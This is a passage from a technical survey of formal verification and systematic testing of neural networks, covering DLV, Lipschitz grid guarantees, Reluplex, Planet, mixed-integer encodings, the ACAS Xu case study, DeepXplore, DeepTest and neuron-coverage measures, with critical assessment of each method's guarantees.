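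DLV applies one manipulation after another, branching at each point, until it leaves the region. If the class never changes, it reports that the network is safe for that image with respect to those manipulations. DLV thus replaces a continuous region with a finite set of points, which is called discretisation. Huang and colleagues justified this by noting that digital images are already discrete, since each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255.

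They demonstrated the search on a network that classifies points as above or below a curve. It has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. They took a square extending 1 in each direction around the point (3.59, 1.11) and checked it in steps of 1, which gave nine points. The network gave all nine the same class, so it passed at the input layer, even though the square contained points of the other class.

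DLV then moved to the first hidden layer. It picked two of the 20 units and built a region of their activations meant to cover the original square. It searched this region in steps that were finer when mapped back to the input, and this time it found a point that the network assigned to the other class. In general, DLV can continue through the network, refining the steps at each layer, until it finds a misclassification or reaches the output.

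DLV relies on Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. DLV uses it to choose regions and steps that cover those of the previous layer. It also uses Z3 to search for an input that would produce a given set of hidden activations, and discards the set if no such input exists.

For image classifiers, DLV started at a hidden layer and selected the units whose activations were furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that changing them was most likely to change the class. Each selected activation could move by 1 in either direction. Huang and colleagues ran everything on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

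| Dataset | Network parameters | Units selected | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | up to 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | up to 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs | not stated | up to 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet | 138,357,544 | up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not stated |

DLV took about 20 minutes to find a change to one of the traffic signs, a stop sign, that made the network label it a speed limit. For ImageNet, DLV changed the class of one street-sign photograph by altering 6,346 activations. It reported another photograph safe after considering 20,000 activations, about 0.6 per cent of the layer.

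Even 150 units with three settings each have more than 10⁷¹ combinations. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the units into groups of five, each with only 243 combinations. They called these groups features and assumed that they were independent. DLV could work through the features in one fixed order or try many orders. Trying many orders took longer but sometimes found smaller perturbations. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the computation needed for verification still grows exponentially with the number of features, making it impractical for larger images.

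### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues claimed that DLV is guaranteed to find any adversarial example within the given region and manipulations, but their theorem requires the manipulations to be minimal. A step is minimal if no smaller step inside it would reveal a class that appears at neither end, so checking the two ends is enough. The steps of 1 in the two-input demonstration were not minimal, so none of the nine points fell in the other class.

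For digital images, it would be enough to check every pixel in steps of one grey level, because pixel values are whole numbers. But even one step either way on each pixel of an MNIST digit gives far too many images to check. Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and they rely on refining the steps from layer to layer. In their image experiments, the steps changed hidden activations by 1. Activations can take fractional values, so an adversarial example could lie between two checked points. They also accepted approximate refinement between layers, because exact refinement made the steps too small to search.

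Goodfellow and Papernot objected to DLV's selection of hidden units. If DLV treats some units as irrelevant, it can miss an adversarial example that depends on them, so it cannot give an absolute guarantee that none exists.

DLV missed adversarial examples when it selected too few units. For one CIFAR-10 image, it found none with up to 125 units, but with 145 it found a version that the network labelled a truck. On 500 MNIST images, it found adversarial examples for 52.3 per cent with up to 75 units, 79 per cent with 150 and 98 per cent with 450. At least 19 per cent of the images therefore had an adversarial example that the search with 150 units missed. Those runs followed a single order of features, so they were not exhaustive even for the selected units. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, since the attacks of 2014 worked by adding up many small, coordinated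 changes.

The claim holds if the steps are minimal, the search covers every combination of them in the region, and each layer's region and steps fully cover those of the layer before. Even then, it applies only to the chosen region. When DLV starts at a hidden layer, that region is a box of activations, and a "safe" result does not establish local robustness within any stated distance of the image.

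### Lipschitz constants and the gaps between grid points

A Lipschitz constant can close the gaps between checked points, because it limits how much the network's output can change from one to the next. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used this to justify discretisation. They covered the region with a grid of spacing τ and argued that checking the grid points is enough if

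$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{\hbar}$$

Here ħ is the Lipschitz constant of the network's confidence, and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs of different classes.

This version has two flaws. First, a continuous network gives almost equal confidence to some pairs of inputs just either side of a class boundary, so the smallest difference ℓ is effectively zero and no grid is fine enough. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but the estimate would be positive only because few of those images lie close to a boundary. Second, they measured distance by summing the changes to all n input values. By that measure, the centre of a grid cell is nτ/2 from the nearest grid point, but their argument works only for distances up to τ/2.

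Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, corrected both. They replaced ℓ with g(x′), the lead of the top class over the runner-up at each grid point x′, and τ with the cell's full diagonal d(τ), which in the L2 norm is τ√n. The condition at every grid point is

$$d(\tau) \le \frac{2\,g(x')}{\max_c\,(\hbar_{\mathrm{top}} + \hbar_c)}$$

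where each class has its own Lipschitz constant and c ranges over the classes other than the top one. If the condition holds, the class cannot change within half a diagonal of any grid point. The distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid then exceeds the true minimum by at most d(τ)/2.

In the example network, s changes by at most twice the largest change to either input. A grid of spacing 0.3 puts nine points in the square around (1, 0.5), and the lowest value of s among them is 0.4. Every point in the square is within 0.15 of a grid point, so s is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 throughout, and the class is A. (The centre alone would be enough here, since s is 1 there and can fall by at most 0.6.)

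The condition is hard to meet near a class boundary, where the lead g is small. If a boundary runs through the region, the condition fails at one or more grid points, apart from exact ties. The condition can therefore prove a region safe, but the error bound is of little use when the region contains an adversarial example.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the Lipschitz constant is known. Their proof still holds if the value used is larger than necessary, but an estimate that is too small invalidates it. CLEVER, for example, uses Lipschitz continuity to estimate a lower bound on robustness, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that Goodfellow showed this estimate can be wrong even in theoretical settings.

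For one MNIST digit, Wu and colleagues bounded the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example between 0.012 and 2.84. The lower bound corresponds to changing a single pixel by about three grey levels, and the upper bound to changing every pixel by about 26. More computation narrows the gap, but each step towards a better lower bound took minutes to hours, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input values.

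## 2017: exact verification with Reluplex and its rivals

Bastani and colleagues fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, which reduced the problem to a linear program, but they searched only the linear piece containing the original image. A verifier that searches every piece in the region gives an exact answer for the whole region, including the points that a grid search would skip.

The example network shows how this works on the square within 0.3 of (1, 0.5). There z₁ runs from 0.9 to 2.1, so the first unit is always active. But z₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so the second unit can be in either state, and we have to split the problem into two cases:

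- If the second unit is active, s = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.2, s is at least 0.4.
- If the second unit is inactive, s = x₁ + x₂. Here x₂ is at least as large as x₁, which is at least 0.7, so s is at least 1.4.

Every point in the square belongs to one of these cases, so the whole square is classified as A. The cases also show that the lowest value of s is exactly 0.4, whereas the Lipschitz bound showed only that s stays above 0.15.

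Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why the problem is hard

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a region makes a neural network's output meet some condition, such as s ≤ 0. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be converted into it. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

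The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle has variables that are either true (1) or false (0), and n clauses such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. For each clause, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

where each q is the value of a variable, or 1 minus that value if the clause asks for the variable to be false. The result is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses, and the total is n exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

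This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network also accepts fractions. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues added two ReLUs for each input x and required

$$\max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon) \in [0, \varepsilon]$$

for a tiny ε. They believed that this forced x to lie within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does not. At x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are 0 and the condition holds. This breaks the proof, because if every input is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, every y is 1, and the output is n even for a puzzle with no solution. Sälzer and Lange replaced the condition with

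$$\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12$$

The left side is the distance from x to ½, so only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

The other half of the proof, that a solution is quick to check, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed to check an input by running the network on it, but did not show that the input could be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check a list of which ReLUs are active, which leaves a single linear program to solve. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Without such a limit, it is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

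Sälzer and Lange disputed the proof of NP-completeness but accepted the claim. NP-completeness describes the worst case, however, and a network trained for a useful task may be much easier to check than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a set of linear equations that these values always satisfy. Some values may lie outside their permitted ranges at first. The algorithm moves them into range one at a time, adjusting other variables to keep the equations true. It stops when every value is in range, or when it finds one that no adjustment can bring into range, which proves that no solution exists.

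Katz and colleagues represented each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h, and allowed them to violate h = max(0, z) temporarily. Reluplex first uses simplex to bring every value into range. It then looks for a pair that violates the equation and repairs the pair by changing either z or h. If the repair pushes another value out of range, Reluplex corrects that value before returning to the ReLUs.

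To check the example network, we would ask Reluplex for a point in the square with s ≤ 0. Its search could begin like this:

1. It sets x₁ to 0.7 and x₂ to 0.2, which makes z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.5. Both h₁ and h₂ are still 0, so s is 0. Every value is in range, but both ReLUs are violated.
2. It raises h₁ to 0.9 to match z₁. Now s is 0.9, which is too high, so it raises h₂ to 0.9 as well and s returns to 0.
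3. Since h₂ no longer matches z₂, it raises z₂ to 0.9 by moving x₁ to 1.1. This raises z₁ to 1.3, so h₁ is wrong again.

No solution exists, so the repairs could never succeed. Reluplex has two ways to avoid repeating them forever. It can tighten bounds, using the equations to narrow the variables' ranges. Here z₁ must be at least 0.9, so the first unit is active and Reluplex can replace h₁ with z₁. It can also split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, which it does only after repairing the same pair five times. If the second unit is active, s is at least 0.4. If it is inactive, h₂ is 0 and s equals z₁, which is at least 0.9. Both cases contradict s ≤ 0, so the square contains no such point.

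When a solution exists, Reluplex may find it without splitting. In the paper's worked example, which also has two ReLUs, it repairs only one pair. On larger networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough for bound tightening to settle the rest. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them, so if the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their other cases.

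### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues cited the 2013 attacks as one reason to want proofs, but their case study was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version then in development looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which worried engineers because certified aircraft hardware has little memory to spare. An experimental replacement used 45 neural networks that together took less than 3 MB.

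Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs vary continuously, so dangerous inputs could lie between the simulated ones.

Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, the intruder, together with two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units.

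Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these five:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
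| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not stated |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The two refuted properties had different consequences. For the last one, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For "never has the worst score", Katz and colleagues later decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The property was wrong because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

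The proved properties also cover less than their descriptions suggest. "Straight ahead and approaching" means that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The proofs do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which would also require a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that for future work.

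They also checked local robustness around five arbitrary points in one network. Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial example within 0.05 of one point, and about ten minutes to prove that there was none within 0.025. Proofs took much longer at larger distances. For another point, a proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which covers all inputs at once. To check it, they used two copies of the network and asked whether any two inputs within δ of each other could produce outputs that differ by more than ε. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and bound tightening is less effective because the inputs are no longer confined to a small region, so they could check global robustness only on small networks.

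Reluplex's developers compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five.

This comparison has two weaknesses. All eight problems had a solution, so the comparison measured how quickly the solvers could find one, not how quickly they could prove that none existed. Katz and colleagues also gave Gurobi a loose description of the ReLUs, which later work showed to be a serious handicap.

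### Planet

Reluplex did not support max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs and were common in image classifiers. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, presented Planet, a tool that supports them. Planet chooses which units are active using a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It uses a linear program to reject bad choices early.

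Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Until the SAT solver has chosen a state for that ReLU, Planet replaces h = max(0, z) with

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

These constraints describe a triangle that contains every true pair of z and h. When the SAT solver has fixed some units, Planet solves a linear program that represents those units exactly and the others by their triangles. If the program has no solution, no way of fixing the remaining units can work, so Planet can discard them all. It then looks for a small group of choices that causes the contradiction and records it, so the SAT solver never tries that combination again. For our square, the triangle already implies that s is at least 0.35, so Planet would not need to split.

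Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. When he added Planet's triangles to their input, both became much faster, and Gurobi beat Planet on most problems. This suggests that the triangles mattered more than Planet's specialised search, although Gurobi also benefited from being a highly optimised commercial product.

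Ehlers also used Planet to verify a small MNIST classifier with 1,341 nodes and 95 per cent accuracy. In under two minutes, Planet proved that changing the pixels of one handwritten 3 by up to 8 per cent of the full range could not turn it into a 4. With changes of up to 12 per cent, it reached no answer in four hours. The property it proved is weaker than local robustness, because it rules out only one of the nine wrong classes and does not cover changes near the image's border.

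Planet could also handle regions other than norm balls. In one test, Ehlers let each pixel change by any amount, as long as the changes to neighbouring pixels differed by no more than 5 per cent of the full range. This was meant to represent stains on scanned paper. Planet proved in nine minutes that no such stain would make the network classify the 3 as a 4.

As with NEVER's robot arm, the hardest questions were those close to the true limit. Planet took about four minutes to find an image that the network scored as a 2 with a lead of 20, and 33 minutes to find one with a lead of 30. It proved in five minutes that a lead of 50 was impossible, but after four hours it had not determined whether a lead of 35 was possible.

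### One binary variable per ReLU

Other researchers left the case splitting to existing solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one binary variable a:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

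If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z, so the unit is active. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or less, so the unit is inactive.

The solver starts by letting the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, the solver is finished. Otherwise it picks a binary variable, tries it at 0 and at 1, and repeats this in each branch. The looser the first problem is, the more branching the solver has to do. With the constraints above, allowing fractional values of a gives exactly Planet's triangle.

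Earlier encodings replaced both u and −l with a single large constant M. This is still exact when a is 0 or 1, but it can make the first problem almost useless. In the example network, the second ReLU's true output is 0 when z₂ = 0, but with M = 10,000 a fractional a allows h₂ to be as high as 5,000. The limit falls to 0.55 with M = 1.1, the smallest value that works here, and to 0.09 with separate bounds of −0.1 and 1.1. Katz and colleagues used "a very large positive constant" when they tested Gurobi, so their results probably understate what such solvers could do.

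Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, reduced M by working out how large each unit's input could get. They tightened these bounds further by solving small mixed-integer programs that each covered a couple of layers. One check of a digit classifier with 200 hidden units took 66 seconds with these additional steps, after reaching the one-hour limit without them.

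Their main aim was to measure the resilience of a whole network instead of its robustness around one image. For a class m, they considered every input to which the network gives m at least α times the probability of any other class. They looked for the smallest total change that could push m out of the top two. Smaller changes can still move m to second place, so the measure doesn't guarantee that the network's answer stays the same. They computed it only for networks with 15 to 70 hidden units, which took up to 37 minutes even with 360 parallel threads. For the larger of these networks, they sometimes needed a high α. One of the guarantees covers only inputs to which the network gives its top class at least 78 times the probability of any other.

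Lomuscio and Maganti, who came from research on verifying multi-agent systems, wanted to know whether a network could ever produce a given bad output. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), they studied a controller with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. They proved, for instance, that when the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right and the cart is near the centre and almost still, the controller always strongly prefers to push right. They reported that their method could easily handle more than 500 ReLUs.

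Tjeng and colleagues first posted their work in November 2017 and later revised it. Besides using separate upper and lower bounds, they computed these bounds only for the small region around each image. They calculated rough bounds first, then computed tighter ones only where the rough bounds left a unit's state undecided. To see how much each step helped, they verified a convolutional MNIST network with one step removed at a time. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds without the gradual refinement, 58 seconds without the restriction to a small region, and about 4,600 seconds with a single M in place of separate bounds.

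They report that their verifier found the closest adversarial example to an MNIST digit in the max norm 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took Reluplex's times from another group's paper instead of running Reluplex themselves, so the ratio is approximate, but a difference in computers is unlikely to explain most of it.

This speed let them count exactly how many test images had an adversarial example within a given distance, which nobody had done before for an MNIST classifier in the max norm. They compared the results with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that takes many gradient steps. The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist changes of the size shown. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it or any permitted version of it.

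| Largest change to a pixel | Error on unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Best earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

With small changes, PGD's results were close to the exact ones. At 0.4, it failed to find existing adversarial examples for almost 1,000 images, nearly 10 per cent of the test set. The earlier proof method had a larger error in the other direction, failing to certify more than 1,300 robust images. Checking all 10,000 test images for the first network took about ten hours on eight processors.

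### What the exact methods assume

All these methods require units made of linear pieces, such as ReLUs and max-pooling. Convolutional layers also work because they are linear. Smooth units, such as NEVER's sigmoids, cannot be divided into a finite number of linear cases. Cheng and colleagues also handled arctangent units, but only by approximating the curve, which gave a lower bound on resilience instead of the exact value.

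The methods also need few undecided units, although the network itself can sometimes be large. Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and reached their time limit on only 0.31 per cent of the images. But the network had been trained to make robustness easy to prove, and it misclassified 73 per cent of ordinary test images. In a similarly trained MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, only about 312 were undecided for a typical image, and verification took 46 seconds. Another MNIST network had 500 ReLUs, of which about 298 were undecided, and verification took 312 seconds. The smaller network took longer partly because the bounds never ruled out wrong classes in advance, whereas for the larger one they typically ruled out about seven of the nine.

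Training can greatly affect verification time even when the architecture is the same. A network trained against PGD attacks had 546 undecided units on average, compared with 121 for one trained to be provable, and took almost 40 times as long to verify. For many images, Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver before it reached an answer, so they could only place the PGD-trained network's error between 4.21 and 7.21 per cent.

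Verification also requires someone to write down the property to be checked. Katz and colleagues could do this for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and there was a lookup table to compare with. Ehlers points out that nobody can state formally what distinguishes every handwritten 2 from every 7, so his digit properties only describe images close to particular pictures.

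The proofs also treat numbers as exact, but the tools mostly used rounded arithmetic for speed. Ehlers added a safety margin of 0.0001 to some comparisons and found no disagreement with Yices, which calculates exactly. Lomuscio and Maganti allowed small errors between layers, up to a total of 0.0001. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues said these checks increased their confidence in the results but acknowledged that they did not guarantee soundness.

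## 2017 to 2018: test methods borrowed from software engineering

Exact verifiers could handle networks with a few hundred undecided ReLUs, but ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, has about 94,000 units. Most ordinary software is also too large to prove correct, so programmers have developed systematic ways to test it. In 2017 and 2018, several groups adapted those methods to neural networks.

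One problem was that nobody could measure how much of a network a test set exercises. Software testers measure coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs, because tests can't reveal a bug in a statement they never run. Statement coverage is useless for a network because, as Pei, Wang and colleagues point out in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, any single input can run every statement. The code does the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows.

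The other gap was that a newly generated input does not come with a correct answer. Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. Attacks do not need one because they change the image so little that the old label must still apply, but this rules out larger changes such as darkness, glare or rain, which matter for self-driving cars.

### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) took its oracle, the means of telling when an output is wrong, from differential testing, in which a tester runs several programs that should do the same job, such as C compilers, and looks for disagreements. If one of three classifiers assigns an image a different class from the other two, at least one of the three is wrong, provided the image has a single right class.

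To measure thoroughness, they introduced neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold t:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here T is the set of test inputs and N the set of units. (The printed formula has "for all x" where the text means "for at least one x".)

DeepXplore starts from a seed input that every network puts in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the input by gradient ascent to increase

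$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c]\ -\ \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\ +\ \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first term keeps the other networks confident in c, and the second pushes network j away from it. In the third, f_n is the output of a randomly chosen unit that no test has activated yet. When the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the input, updates its record of activated units and moves to the next seed. Without the coverage term, this is a white-box attack on one network that tries to leave the others unaffected.

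The changes can be visible because no person has to label the results. For images, Pei and colleagues lightened or darkened every pixel by the same amount, covered part of the picture with a rectangle, or added small black rectangles to imitate dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, they only added entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components.

They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, using 2,000 seeds each time:

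| Dataset | Networks | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Three sizes of LeNet | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Road images with steering angles | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF malware | Three networks with two to four hidden layers | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android malware | Three networks with two hidden layers | 2,000 |

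In one case, a driving network steered left on a road photograph but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. On a laptop, finding the first input on which the networks disagreed usually took less than a second for digits, road images and PDFs, and about six to eight seconds for Android apps.

The evidence for neuron coverage itself was weaker. Ten random inputs ran every line of each network's code but activated at most 34 per cent of its units at a threshold of 0.75. In the largest LeNet, two digits of the same class shared about 74 of their 84 active units on average, compared with about 46 for two digits of different classes. Which units are active therefore depends partly on the class, but this doesn't show that activating more units exposes more errors.

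Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore on MNIST with and without the coverage term. The term raised coverage by only one or two percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements, for example from 871 to 776. They argued that the term made the inputs more diverse, and that diversity matters more than the number of inputs because a tester can produce endless variants of one failure. But they measured diversity as the average distance between each new image and its seed. They only lightened or darkened the digits in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness.

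Full coverage was also easy to reach. Starting from nine seed digits, DeepXplore took less than eight seconds to activate every unit it counted. Pei and colleagues had left the fully connected layers, where some units were very hard to activate, out of the count.

They then added 100 of the new inputs to the MNIST training set, labelled each by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more epochs. They report that this improved accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. The networks had already scored between 98.33 and 98.96 per cent on ordinary test digits, so their accuracy there could rise by less than 2 points.

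Disagreements between networks also helped to find bad training data. Pei and colleagues trained one network on correct MNIST labels and another on a copy in which 30 per cent of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network called 9 and the second called 1. They then searched for the training images most similar to these, and identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled ones.

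DeepXplore cannot find an error that all the networks it compares share. Earlier work on transfer suggests that such errors are more likely than Pei and colleagues thought. They reasoned that developers usually build and train their networks independently, but even networks trained on separate halves of MNIST shared weaknesses. The networks DeepXplore compared had more in common than those did. For instance, all three driving networks were versions of one design, and Pei and colleagues trained them on the same images. If those images included no white lorry against a bright sky, all three networks might miss one. The majority vote would then give that image the wrong label in the new training data.

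### DeepTest

A developer with only one network needs a different oracle. Metamorphic testing provides one by checking whether a program's outputs on related inputs are related as expected. A tester may not know the shortest distance between two towns, but a route planner should give the same distance in both directions if every road is two-way. Local robustness is one such relation, in which the inputs differ by a small perturbation.

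Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school. The networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, predict a steering angle from camera images. Tian and colleagues changed the images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. They made the fog and rain with Photoshop filters. The steering should barely change, but a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles, so they allowed some error:

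$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \le \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θ_{t,i} is the network's angle for the changed image, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images. DeepTest reports an error when the left side is larger.

With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
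|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |

Rambo in fog accounts for about 65 per cent of the total, so the total reflects one network's trouble with one filter more than the performance of the three networks in general. The count also depends heavily on λ. For fog, it falls from 9,018 at λ = 1 to 2,801 at λ = 10. Even λ = 5 allows large errors. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, and Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so its steering could be almost 14 degrees off before DeepTest reported an error.

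They checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms. The rate is low partly because they filtered the tests. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so for simple changes they counted errors only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its original value. This removes unfair tests, but it also removes any setting at which the network fails on most images, even if the change is only a slight blur.

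DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose which changes to combine. It applied two random changes to a seed image, kept the result if it activated new units, and gave priority to the changes that had worked. On Chauffeur's image-processing network, 100 original images activated 46 per cent of the units. Applying seven kinds of change to these images, each at ten settings, produced 7,000 images and raised this to 75 per cent. The guided search reached 88 per cent with 254 images.

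Tian and colleagues compared coverage with the steering angle because they wanted to show that coverage also reflects what a network does. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. They took these results as support for coverage-guided testing because all three correlations were statistically significant, but with many images even a negligible correlation can be significant.

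They also retrained Epoch on two-thirds of the fog and rain images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The network also improved slightly on the original images. The test images had the same artificial weather as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would do in real fog.

DeepTest tried only a few settings of each change, such as rotations in steps of 3 degrees. A related tool, VeriVis, can test every setting for a given image. Pixel positions and values are whole numbers, so rotating an image through every possible angle produces only a finite number of different pictures. For an image with n pixels, at most n³ angles are enough to produce them all. If a network classifies all these pictures correctly, this proves that no rotation in the chosen range can make it misclassify that image.

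### What full neuron coverage can miss

Tian and colleagues stated the assumption behind coverage-guided testing, which is that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar neuron coverage. If so, these inputs form an equivalence class, and a tester needs only one input from each class.

The example network shows how full neuron coverage can miss an error. At (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5. Both units are active, so with a threshold of 0 this single input gives 100 per cent neuron coverage, and the network answers A. At (1, −0.1), h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 1.1. The same two units are active, but s is −0.2 and the network answers B. A tester who stopped at full coverage after the first input would never see the network answer B, and would miss the error if A were the correct answer at (1, −0.1).

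Neuron coverage records only whether each unit is active, while the class here depends on which unit's output is larger. In a ReLU network, the states of all the units together identify only the linear piece that contains the input, and a class boundary can run through a piece, as it does here along x₂ = 0. Neuron coverage also counts each unit separately, so it ignores which units are active together.

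Pei and colleagues justified counting units one at a time by citing evidence that each unit tends to learn its own feature. If networks instead store features in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, activating a unit once may not exercise every feature that uses it.

### DeepGauge

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five more detailed measures. They first run the training data through the network and record each unit's lowest and highest output. They then measure a test set as follows:

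- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each unit's recorded range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
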